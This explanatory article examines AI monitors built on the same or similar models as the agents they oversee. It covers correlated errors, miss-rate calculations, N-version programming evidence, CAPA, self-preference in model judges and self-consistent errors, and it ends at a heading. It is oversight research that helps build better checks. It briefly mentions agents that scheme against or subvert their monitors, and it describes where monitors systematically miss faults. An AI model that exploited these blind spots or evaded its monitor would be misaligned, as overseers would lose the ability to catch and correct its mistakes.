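# Using AI models to monitor other AI systems: shared blind spots and how to test for them

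## What an AI monitor does and what a shared blind spot is

An AI monitor is a program that reads records of an AI system's work and flags cases that look wrong. The monitored system is usually an agent, a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, for example to search a database, edit a file or send a payment. The monitor is increasingly a language model too. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of language models as monitors as common, alongside traditional security and network monitoring. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues work at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body that tests frontier models before release.

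Conventional software monitoring looks for crashes, slow responses and numbers out of range. An agent that pays a refund to the wrong customer may produce none of these, so a person or another system has to read what the agent did. People can do that for a few hundred cases, but *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a review for the US standards agency NIST, cites a warning that human overseers may not keep up with the speed and complexity of live systems. Companies therefore use AI models to review what agents do.

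An AI agent's monitor is often the same model that runs the agent, or a closely related one, so it can miss the mistakes the agent makes. A shared blind spot is a kind of mistake that the agent tends to make and the monitor tends to miss for the same reason.

### One run, from the agent's action to the human reviewer

For example, an online shop might use an agent to handle refund requests. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The agent looks up the order, reads the shop's refund policy, refunds $40 through the payment system and replies to the customer. A run is one task like this from start to finish. The recorded steps of the run (inputs, tool calls, outputs and sometimes the model's written reasoning) form its trace.

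The shop's payment system also logs the transfer, and a dashboard counts the money refunded each hour. Together, these traces, logs and numerical measurements are called telemetry. Telemetry can have gaps, and a monitor cannot judge a run that left no usable record. Rao and colleagues report that participants in NIST's 2025 workshops complained about the difficulty of logging across distributed infrastructure. Because of such gaps, *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) treats coverage (whether monitors watch every place where agents work) as a separate claim from capability (whether a monitor would detect the misbehaviour).

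The monitor receives all or part of the trace, or a summary of it, along with written instructions. In the shop's case, these include the refund policy and a list of things to look for. The monitor returns a verdict or a suspicion score. If it returns a score, the shop picks a threshold, and every run that scores above it raises an alert. A lower threshold catches more faults but also flags more legitimate refunds.

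A fault here means a run in which the agent did something wrong, whether by mistake or against instructions. An anomaly is a departure from normal behaviour in the telemetry. Either often occurs without the other. For example, refunds may double in the week after Christmas even though the agent did nothing wrong, and a $40 refund that the shop did not owe looks much like any other $40 refund.

Some monitors act before the agent's action takes effect and can block it, while others work offline, after the fact. For the shop, this timing determines whether a reviewer can stop the $40 or has to try to get it back. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a study of how AI developers watch the agents they use in-house, describes an offline process in which a monitor checks transcripts and flags some for human review. Later filters can discard a transcript after the monitor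 has flagged it. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a longer process that starts with probes on a model's internal activations and ends with a human response.

The final reviewer is a person with limited attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue" among users of its coding agent, who had to approve commands one by one and over time stopped looking closely. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of these prompts. The figure shows that users rarely refuse, but not that they let bad commands through, since most of the commands were probably harmless, as Anthropic grants.

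### Counting the monitor's errors

Suppose that the refund agent completes 100,000 runs a day and that 200 of them are faulty, or one in 500. Before launch, the shop tested the monitor on runs whose correctness it knew. The monitor passed 10% of the faulty runs as normal, which is its miss rate. It flagged 1% of the clean runs, which is its false-alarm rate. If both rates hold in production, a day looks like this:

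| | Monitor flags the run | Monitor passes the run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Clean runs | 998 | 98,802 | 99,800 |
| Total | 1,178 | 98,822 | 100,000 |

The monitor should therefore miss 20 faults and raise 998 false alarms beside 180 true ones. Precision is the share of alerts that are real:

180 / (180 + 998) ≈ 0.153, or about 15%.

Clean runs outnumber faulty ones by 499 to 1, so even a false-alarm rate of 1% produces far more false alarms than real catches. With the same 180 catches, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.18% for half of the alerts to be real. Accuracy doesn't help in judging such a monitor, because this one is right on 98.98% of runs, while a monitor that never flagged anything would be right on 99.8%.

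Even at 15% precision, the monitor saves reviewers a lot of work. If each run takes five minutes to review, the 1,178 alerts take about 98 hours, or a day's work for twelve people. Reading all 100,000 runs in a day would take more than a thousand people. But the twelve reviewers would spend most of that day on false alarms, and a reviewer who dismissed every alert without reading it would be right 85% of the time.

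False alarms go to a reviewer, so the shop can calculate the monitor's precision from an ordinary day's reviews. But the 20 missed faults are among the 98,822 runs that passed, roughly one in 4,900, and nobody has a reason to open those runs. The shop's only estimate of the miss rate is therefore the 10% from its test.

The 10% miss rate also covers only the monitor, and the whole chain can miss more. GovAI criticizes Anthropic for reporting the rate at which monitors flagged constructed attack transcripts but not the rate at which those transcripts reached a human. In the shop, suppose that a second filter wrongly discards one in ten true alerts and that tired reviewers wrongly dismiss one in ten of the rest. Of the 180 faults the monitor caught, 162 remain after the filter and about 146 after the reviewers. The shop as a whole then misses 27% of its faults.

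### Why builders use the same model for both jobs

The first reason to use the same model as both agent and monitor is reading ability. If a shop chose the best model it could get for its agent, that model is also the best available reader of orders, policies and long traces. A weaker monitor may lose track of a run with sixty tool calls, or flag a correct but unusual decision because it cannot follow the steps that led there. The same holds at an AI developer, where the strongest available monitor may be the newest internal model, which is also the agent.

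What counts as a fault depends on the business. Rao and colleagues list this among the barriers to monitoring, and one of their workshop participants said the lack of standard metrics across uses makes general monitoring tools hard to build. A language model avoids much of this problem because the builder can give it the refund policy in plain English. If the same model already applies that policy as the agent, it needs little further explanation to act as the monitor.

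It is also cheaper and simpler to build the monitor on the agent's own model. The shop already has a contract with the model's supplier, working code and permission to send customer data there, so a first version of the monitor needs little more than a new prompt. Using a second supplier would require another contract and let another company handle customers' records. An AI developer that used another developer's model would have to show a rival its internal transcripts. Participants in the NIST workshops warned that organisations may skip monitoring because of its cost, and a monitor that shares the agent's model is much better than none.

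These are sound reasons, but the strongest, reading ability, only addresses how many faults a monitor catches overall. A builder also needs to know which faults it catches, because the agent's mistakes are not a random sample of all possible mistakes. A model that reads well can have the lowest miss rate on a general test and still be the worst choice for catching the errors of another copy of itself.

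Using AI models to monitor other AI systems is widespread, at least among the companies that build the models. At the start of 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, wrote in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) that AI companies, outside organisations and governments already used AI monitors during training, evaluation and deployment. By December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) called it "typical to use one frontier AI agent to monitor another", with the monitor reading both the actions and the reasoning text. In a November post on the evaluation group Apollo Research's approach, monika_j and Hobbhahn wrote that monitors are now the main oversight of agents inside AI developers and are "often built from the developers' own internal models".

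The words "typical" and "often" come from people close to the practice, not from surveys. UK AISI's phrase covers monitors from a different developer as well as copies of the agent. Outsiders have had little data, and GovAI knew of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that had published anything about their offline monitoring. It is even less clear how often an ordinary business, such as the shop, uses one model for both jobs, although cost and convenience give it at least as much reason to do so.

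### What the monitor can share with the agent

The shop's policy allows refunds within 30 days of purchase. A customer buys a lamp on 1 March, receives it on 8 March and asks for a refund on 4 April, which is 34 days after purchase and 27 days after delivery. The agent counts from delivery and issues the refund. The monitor, which runs on the same model, reads the same policy sentence, also counts from delivery, and passes the run.

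Suppose 50 of the 200 daily faults are of this kind, and the monitor misses all of them along with 10% of the other 150. It now misses 65 faults a day instead of 20, a miss rate of 32.5%. Reviewers see little of this change. Alerts fall about 4%, from 1,178 to 1,133 a day, which normal daily variation could explain, and precision slips from 15% to 12%.

The failure in the lamp case requires no intent to deceive. The agent and the monitor both misread a date rule, and neither hides anything. Much of the concern about AI monitors is about agents that try to evade them. Participants in the NIST workshops asked how to tell whether a model is scheming against its monitoring, and monika_j and Hobbhahn concentrate on whether anyone would notice an agent subverting a monitor. That danger is real, but monitors are also there to catch ordinary mistakes. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes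 alongside unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies among the things that effective monitoring can detect.

In the lamp case the two systems share a model, but different models can also share a blind spot. Models from one developer may have training data, training methods or a base model in common, and such a group is called a model family. A smaller, cheaper model from the agent's family may have learned to read "30 days" in the same way. The natural remedy is to use a monitor from another developer, which works only if that model reads the rule differently.

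A monitor can also rely on the same evidence as the agent, and using a different model doesn't fix that. Suppose a customer who bought a lamp sends back an empty box, and the warehouse system marks the lamp as returned. The agent reads "returned" and issues a refund. A monitor from another developer reads the same field and approves the refund, as would a careful human who saw only that screen. A separate record, such as the parcel's weight, would be needed to reveal the error.

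*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes monitoring that reads only an agent's actions from monitoring that also reads its reasoning. The paper argues that reading actions alone gives a baseline of oversight for tasks where a harmful action is obviously incriminating. A refund is not obviously incriminating, because the call to the payment system has the same form whether or not the shop owes the money. The reasoning text gives the monitor more information, but the agent wrote it. If the agent wrongly wrote "the item has come back", the monitor may accept the error as fact.

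Finally, the monitor may have passed a test that covers only what the agent treats as a fault. Suppose the shop asked its model to write 500 faulty runs for the test before launch. The model produced refunds to the wrong account and refunds of ten times the price, but none with the days counted from delivery, since it does not treat those as faults. The monitor caught 90% of the set and went into service. The shared test hides misses caused by the other two kinds of sharing, though it causes none itself, so the dashboard still shows a 10% miss rate when the true rate is 32.5%.

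Tests that people assemble can also miss the less obvious failures. OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently, but GovAI objects that outsiders learn little from this if employees notice only the obvious cases. The same study warns that results on constructed attacks are informative only when the attacks resemble real ones. Finding the missed failures requires ground truth, which is knowledge of whether a run was faulty that does not come from the monitor or a similar model. Rao and colleagues cite researchers who found that true labels for live systems are often late, costly or missing. The shop might wait three months for an accountant to check a sample of refunds against the purchase dates. The model could label the same sample in an afternoon, but it would wrongly mark the lamp refund as correct.

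## Measuring how often monitor and agent fail together

The shop's test measured the miss rate on invented faults, but the shop needs the rate on faults its agent actually makes. A short calculation relates the two rates.

### The miss rate on the agent's own faults

A refund request for a broken kettle with one receipt is easy to handle, while one for an order with two discount codes, a partial return and a late delivery is hard. For each request, let a be the chance that the agent handles it wrongly, and let m be the chance that the monitor would pass the run if the agent did get it wrong. E[a] and E[m] are the averages of a and m over all the requests the shop receives.

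The chance that the agent fails on a request and the monitor misses the fault is a × m, and the average of this product over all requests is E[am]. Dividing it by E[a], the share of runs that are faulty, gives the monitor's miss rate on real faults. The covariance of a and m, Cov(a, m) = E[am] − E[a]E[m], is positive if the two chances tend to be high on the same requests. Substituting it gives:

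E[am] / E[a] = E[m] + Cov(a, m) / E[a]

E[m] is the miss rate the shop would find by planting faults in randomly chosen requests. Real faults cluster where the agent is weak, and the second term corrects for that.

Suppose 90% of the shop's requests are easy and 10% are hard, with these rates:

| | Requests per day | Agent fails on | Faults | Monitor misses | Missed faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
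| Easy | 90,000 | 0.1% | 90 | 5% | 4.5 |
| Hard | 10,000 | 1.1% | 110 | 55% | 60.5 |
| All | 100,000 | 0.2% | 200 | 32.5% | 65 |

The monitor misses 65 faults a day because more than half of the faults fall on the hard requests, where its miss rate is 55%. If it missed faults at the average of m over requests, which is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55% = 10%, it would miss 20 a day. In the formula, E[am] is 0.00065 and E[a]E[m] is 0.0002, so the covariance is 0.00045. Dividing this small covariance by E[a] = 0.002 adds 22.5 percentage points to the miss rate.

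The total is the same as in the lamp example, but here the monitor catches some faults of every kind, including almost half of those on hard requests.

The second term is zero if the monitor is equally good on every request. A monitor that missed 20% of faults on easy and hard requests alike would have twice the miss rate in the test but miss only 40 faults a day. The covariance can also be negative. A monitor that missed 5% of faults on hard requests and about 10.6% on easy ones would still average 10% but miss only 15 of the 200 faults.

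### Twenty-seven programs for the same task

Engineers of safety-critical software faced the same problem in the 1980s. Because testing may not reveal every bug in a program, some engineers used N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program, the versions run side by side, and the majority answer is used. A two-program form controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310. The reliability expected from this technique depends on the programs failing independently. If two programs each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are unrelated, both fail on only one input in a million.

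Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. The specification described an anti-missile system that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases, with a different set for each program so that a common test would not filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already gone through several million tests.

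The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, more than one would have failed on about 126 inputs. Instead, this happened on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many, and on two of them eight programs failed at once.

One pair of programs in their results can stand in for an agent and its monitor. A program from Virginia failed on 323 of the million inputs, and a program from Irvine failed on 936, including those 323. As a check on the Virginia program, the Irvine program would have been right on more than 99.9% of inputs but wrong on every input where the Virginia program failed. This pair is extreme, and many other pairs never failed together.

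Some of the shared faults came from the same misunderstanding. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one student forgot that three points can also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make the same mistakes there.

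The result started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students blamed it on casual methods, classroom programmers and inadequate testing. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They added that the critics had counted identical faults in the code, whereas a voting system is less reliable whenever programs fail on the same input, even if the faults differ. A later NASA experiment with 20 programs, in which one of the critics took part, also found that failures were not independent. Cai, Vouk and Lyu, who was one of the original critics, still called the correlation of faults "a debatable topic" in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version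 Programming*. The NASA replication makes it hard to blame the result on careless students, but it is still unclear how strong the dependence is in other software.

In Knight and Leveson's data, extra versions still reduced failures. The average three-program system failed on 0.004% of inputs, compared with 0.07% for the average single program. This reduction was large, but smaller than it would have been if the programs had failed independently.

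At NASA, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed mathematically why separate work doesn't guarantee separate failures. For each input, let θ be the share of programmers whose program would fail on it. If two programmers work independently, the chance that both programs fail on that input is θ². Over all inputs the average is:

E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

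The first term on the right is the chance of a joint failure under independence. The variance of θ can't be negative, so two programs fail together more often than that unless every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrated this with two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26, not 0.25. Such small differences matter for very reliable systems. In one of their hypothetical cases, five programs would bring the failure rate below one in a billion if failures were independent, but seventeen were needed when difficulty varied between inputs.

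Dividing by E[θ] gives E[θ] + Var(θ)/E[θ], which is the shop's formula for an agent and a monitor with identical weak spots. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to programs written by different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. The variance then becomes a covariance, as in the formula for the refund agent. Programs written by two methods with opposite weak spots would fail together even less often than independent programs. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in the Knight and Leveson data and a negative one only in a rather contrived experiment. It concludes that engineers have to measure dependence and cannot assume there is none.

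The programs in these experiments solved the same problem separately, but a monitor reads the agent's work before it judges. It may catch a mistake it would have made itself, or accept an answer it would never have given. So m has to be the chance that the monitor passes a faulty run, not the chance that it would fail at the agent's task.

### Error consistency and CAPA

Measuring a and m for an agent requires many known faults. Researchers who compare language models usually have simpler data, the models' answers to a shared set of test questions, and use it to calculate how similar the models' mistakes are.

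Geirhos and colleagues proposed one such measure, error consistency, in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people. It starts with the observed agreement, c_obs, which is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong. Two accurate models agree often even if their errors are unrelated, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

c_exp = acc₁ × acc₂ + (1 − acc₁)(1 − acc₂)

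error consistency = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here acc₁ and acc₂ are the models' accuracies. Suppose two models each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. Chance agreement is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. If both are wrong on 50 of the same questions, both are right on 850, so c_obs is (850 + 50) / 1,000 = 0.90 and error consistency is 0.08 / 0.18 ≈ 0.44. When one model is wrong, the other is also wrong half the time, compared with 10% of the time across all questions.

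Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, pointed out two weaknesses. Error consistency counts two models as agreeing when they give different wrong answers, and it ignores how confident each model is. They proposed CAPA, or Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, which uses the probability that each model assigns to each answer option. For one question, the observed agreement is the sum over all options of the first model's probability times the second's, and c_obs is the average of these sums over all questions. The chance agreement is:

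c_exp = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) × average of 1/(n − 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and n is the number of options in a question. CAPA is then (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp), as before. It is 0 for models that agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and positive for models that make similar mistakes.

Suppose each of the 1,000 questions in the example has four options and both models are always certain. Suppose also that they choose the same wrong option on 40 of the 50 questions they both get wrong. Then c_obs is 0.85 + 0.04 = 0.89, c_exp is 0.81 + 0.01/3 ≈ 0.813, and CAPA is about 0.41. If they had chosen different wrong options on all 50, CAPA would fall to about 0.20, while error consistency would stay at 0.44.

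This distinction matters for a monitor that works out its own answer. If the agent refunds $40 when the shop owes $30, and the monitor wrongly calculates $35, the monitor will still flag the run. It would pass the run only if it also arrived at $40.

However, neither measure can replace the miss rate on real faults, because both treat all questions alike. In the refund example, error consistency between the agent's failures and the monitor's would-be misses is about 0.009, almost zero, even though the shared weak spots more than triple the number of missed faults. The agent fails so rarely that overlapping errors barely affect the overall agreement.

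### What tests of language models have found

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to study judges, language models that grade other models' answers. They posed 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, both as multiple choice and as open questions. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's true accuracy and its similarity to each judge. Nine judges then marked the open answers of 39 models as right or wrong, without seeing the correct answers.

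Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

Part of the 0.84 correlation comes from accuracy, since good judges are more similar to good models, which deserve higher scores. When Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained significant for all nine judges. The scores include both correct answers that a judge rightly accepted and wrong answers that it should have rejected, so they don't directly give a miss rate. Goel and colleagues also don't claim that similarity causes the higher scores.

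They then compared 130 models on two sets of questions, grouping models of similar accuracy and comparing each one only with models from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity increased only slightly on harder questions, so difficulty did not explain most of the trend.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied over 350 models using a simpler measure, the rate at which two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On the HELM leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average rate was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose randomly among the three wrong options. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

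A shared developer explained some of this agreement, but on HELM it added only about 2 percentage points. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two models of average accuracy. On HuggingFace, a shared developer added about 7 points and higher accuracy added about 5. A team that switches its monitor to another developer's strongest model may therefore keep much of the overlap between monitor and agent.

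Kim and colleagues also used models as judges, counting an answer as correct if it matched the judge's own. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because shared wrong answers counted as correct. They underrated more accurate models because right answers counted as wrong when the judge's own answer was wrong.

The 60% figure measures how often two models choose the same option when both are wrong, which is not the judge's miss rate. A judge of this kind passes a wrong answer only if it gets the same question wrong and chooses the same option. If it were wrong on half of the questions that the other model missed, 60% agreement would mean that it passed 30% of the wrong answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures separately how often both models are wrong and how often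 they then choose the same option. It also replaces the random-choice baseline with one for each question, based on how often other models agree on a wrong answer. This is fairer because some wrong options are more tempting than others, so two models can choose the same one without being unusually similar.

Errors in the tests can also inflate agreement. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined the 160 MMLU-Pro questions that all 37 models in its sample got "wrong" and found that some of the agreement came from flaws in the test. A very accurate model makes few real errors, so flawed questions make up a larger share of its recorded errors. This could partly explain why similarity rises with accuracy, though probably not the large gap between 60% and 33%.

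### From test questions to agents

The two 2025 studies used models from 2024 or earlier, and answering exam questions differs from reviewing a refund, where a monitor can compare the agent's steps with a written policy. The monitor also has only two possible verdicts, so it can approve a faulty action without making the same error as the agent. Knight and Leveson similarly found that programs with different faults can fail on the same input.

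Models also share errors outside multiple-choice tests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Some correlation is inevitable in forecasting, since a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

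The closest test of the refund formula comes from coding agents. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) collected attempts by 35 agents to fix 250 real software issues and used tests, rather than a model's opinion, to determine whether each fix worked. Three judges, including the recent GPT-6 Sol, then assessed the fixes. They accepted failed fixes far more often when few other agents had solved the same issue. The acceptance rate for failed fixes was higher on issues that no other agent had solved than on issues that all the others had solved, by 48 percentage points for the Gemini judge, 39 for GPT-6 Sol and 38 for GPT-5 mini. The judges were therefore weakest where agents failed most, so the covariance between a and m was positive.

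In the same experiment, judges were more likely to accept failed fixes from stronger agents than from weaker ones on the same issue. A team that upgrades its agent may therefore have fewer faults, but its monitor may miss a larger share of them.

This covariance could come from difficulty alone, because some issues are hard for any reader. If so, changing the monitor's model would help only if the new model had trouble with different issues. *Verification Mirage* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of using the same model as both agent and monitor. It gave models only wrong answers to medical image questions, so every acceptance was a miss, and hid which model had written each answer. Even after adjusting for the checking model's leniency, the model that wrote the answer and the dataset, it found that every model was more likely to accept its own errors than those of other models.

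Other results from 2026 suggest that recent models differ enough for a change of monitor to help. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 as checkers of agents' work. Their errors overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. Agents also differ in their typical faults. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) examined 131 airline-service runs in which an agent completed the task but broke rules along the way. Kimi K2 Thinking mostly breached policy, while Mistral Large 3 more often got refund sums wrong or invented flight details. Agents with different typical faults may still fail on the same difficult requests, so these profiles alone don't show that one would catch the other's mistakes.

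These studies suggest that the refund shop's covariance is probably positive, but they don't show how large it is. The shop could sort its requests into groups, such as single-item orders and partial returns, and estimate a and m for each, but this would miss any covariance within a group. For example, if the lamp faults all occur among orders that look easy, the group's averages wouldn't reflect this overlap and the calculated miss rate would be too low. The shop can avoid this problem by running the monitor on a representative sample of faults the agent actually made. The share of these faults that the monitor passes is a direct estimate of E[am]/E[a], provided the shop found them without the monitor's help.

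## Why a monitor built on the same model accepts the agent's mistakes

To make the monitor miss fewer real faults, a builder has to know why it misses them. The agent and the monitor may share a wrong assumption, which the model may repeat however often someone asks. The model may also favour text that resembles its own, or judge an action more leniently when the conversation presents it as the model's own. Moving the monitor to a new conversation fixes the last problem but does little about the other two.

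### A shared false assumption

Suppose the shop's order system writes the month first, so 03/04 means 4 March. On 20 April a customer asks for a refund on a toaster bought on 03/04. The agent reads the date as 3 April, counts 17 days and pays the refund. The correct count is 47 days, which is past the 30-day limit. The monitor runs on the same model, so it too reads the date as 3 April, counts 17 days and passes the run.

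The monitor has repeated the agent's calculation with the same wrong input, so more careful arithmetic would not help. This kind of miss is visible in the monitor's explanation, where the reasoning is sound but uses the agent's wrong number.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studies such checks with 37 models and nine sets of problems with known answers, including mathematics, Sudoku and science questions. It measures the benefit of a check by its verifier gain, the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the share of all solutions that are correct. If a model solves 60% of problems and 75% of the solutions the checker accepts are correct, the gain is 15 percentage points. A checker that accepts everything has a gain of zero.

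The gain was smallest when models checked their own solutions and largest when they checked solutions from another family. It also fell as the two models' solutions became more similar. More accurate models were more likely to accept wrong solutions that they or their own family had produced, but slightly less likely to accept wrong solutions from other families.

A shared assumption is only part of the explanation, because many recent models already check their work while solving a problem. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of the outputs of Qwen3 models and 73% of those of DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Any mistakes left in such a model's answers have already passed one check, so a second check by the same model is unlikely to catch many of them.

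A different model may read 03/04 correctly, but the same model may too if the shop tells it how the order system writes dates. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) tested the value of such written rules. Claude models wrote small Python functions from short requests, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote tests to find the bugs. Hand-written tests that no model saw determined which functions were wrong. When Sonnet planned its tests without the written specification, it found 2 of 30 bugs. With the specification as a plain paragraph, it found 27, and with a checklist and one test per rule, it found all 30.

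Writing more tests without the specification did not close the gap, even when Haeri and Ghelichi combined eight independent sets. The specification also reduced false alarms. Sonnet's tests failed a third of the correct functions when it had only the request and an instruction to cover unusual cases, but none when it had the specification. These were small tasks whose requests left out important rules. On well-specified algorithmic problems, the specification made no difference.

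Written rules also don't help if the model misreads them. In the lamp case, the policy stated that the 30 days run from purchase, but both systems still counted from delivery. A few lines of ordinary code that subtract one date from the other are a better check for a rule like this. If the shop asks the same model to write that code, a person should test it on an order dated 03/04, because the code may repeat the mistake.

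### Errors that repeat every time

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Many builders therefore ask several times and treat disagreement as a warning. This can work when the model is guessing. But if the model reads 03/04 as 3 April every time and the writer meant 4 March, asking fifteen times will produce the same wrong answer, and the model will appear certain.

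Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call these self-consistent errors. They took a model's most likely answer to a question, drew 15 more answers with some randomness, and counted an error as self-consistent if all 16 were wrong and meant the same thing. They then tested four ways of detecting errors on general-knowledge and science questions.

The table gives the range of each detector's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) over four models and two sets of questions. For a monitor, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty case gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct one. A perfect monitor scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

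| What the detector uses | AUROC on errors that vary | AUROC on self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among repeated answers | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| The model's own opinion of its answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| A classifier trained on the model's internal activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

The collapse in the first row follows partly from the definition, since a detector that looks for disagreement can't find errors selected for showing no disagreement. The other rows are more informative. Asking a model whether its own answer is right is close to what a same-model monitor does, and this method also did worse on self-consistent errors.

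Tan and colleagues tested nine models from the Qwen and Llama families and found that larger models made far fewer errors in which the wrong answer changed when the question was repeated. The number of self-consistent errors, in which the model gives the same wrong answer each time, stayed about the same or rose slightly with size. Repeating questions may therefore catch a smaller share of a larger model's mistakes.

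Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, examined agreement on harder questions. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course ran OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on four-option graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. They drew 50 answers per question, 265,000 in total. Agreement predicted correctness only weakly, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59.

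On the science questions, the full GPT-4.1 agreed with itself more than the smaller models did, but its agreement was a poor guide to whether an answer was correct. On 77% of its results, at least 80% of the answers were the same, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. GPT-4.1 mini reached this level of agreement on 62% of its results, and the majority answer was wrong in 36% of those cases. Across all the science questions, the full model was slightly less accurate than mini, at 48% compared with 52%.

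On 28% of the science questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who ran the question, even though each wrote their own prompt. A few questions were probably ambiguous or had wrong answer keys, which inflates this number. The study tested models trained to reason at length only in a small check on Claude models, where Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the science questions and was wrong on 36% of those.

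Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, reanalysed Ding's data to find the source of the agreement on wrong answers. They simulated answers drawn independently according to the model's usual preferences on each question. For the GPT-4.1 models, this reproduced 81–93% of the agreement on the science questions and 59–78% on the mathematics questions. For five open-weight models, it reproduced nearly all of it. Repeated answers therefore agree mostly because the model has the same preferences each time it is asked.

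A majority vote can make a monitor worse when the monitor is usually wrong about a case. Suppose the monitor has a 90% chance of approving the toaster refund each time the shop asks, so asking once catches the fault one time in ten. If the shop asks 15 times and follows the majority, it catches the fault about one time in 30,000. Raising an alert when any of the 15 answers objects would catch it 79% of the time, but with a 1% false-alarm rate per question, up to 14% of clean runs could also trigger an alert. Neither rule helps if the model misreads the date every time.

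Changing how the question is presented can reveal more than repeating it. When Ding shuffled the answer options, GPT-4.1 mini kept the same majority answer in only 35% of the cases tested, so part of its apparent certainty came from the position of the options. The shop could write its dates in a different format or reorder the records before asking again, although Ding tested exam questions, not agents' work.

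Using a second model is the other obvious remedy, but the studies differ on how much it would help. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. They also improved detection of self-consistent errors by adding a classifier trained on a second model's activations, which raised AUROC from 0.79 to 0.87 for Llama 3.1 8B's answers to the science questions. But Ding found that GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 15 questions they both got wrong, about twice the chance rate.

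The two results are compatible. Ding counted only questions that both models got wrong, each with three wrong options, whereas Tan and colleagues counted all of one model's self-consistent errors on open-ended questions. A second model can catch many of the errors that the first one repeats, but agreement between the two doesn't prove that a refund was correct.

### Preference for familiar text

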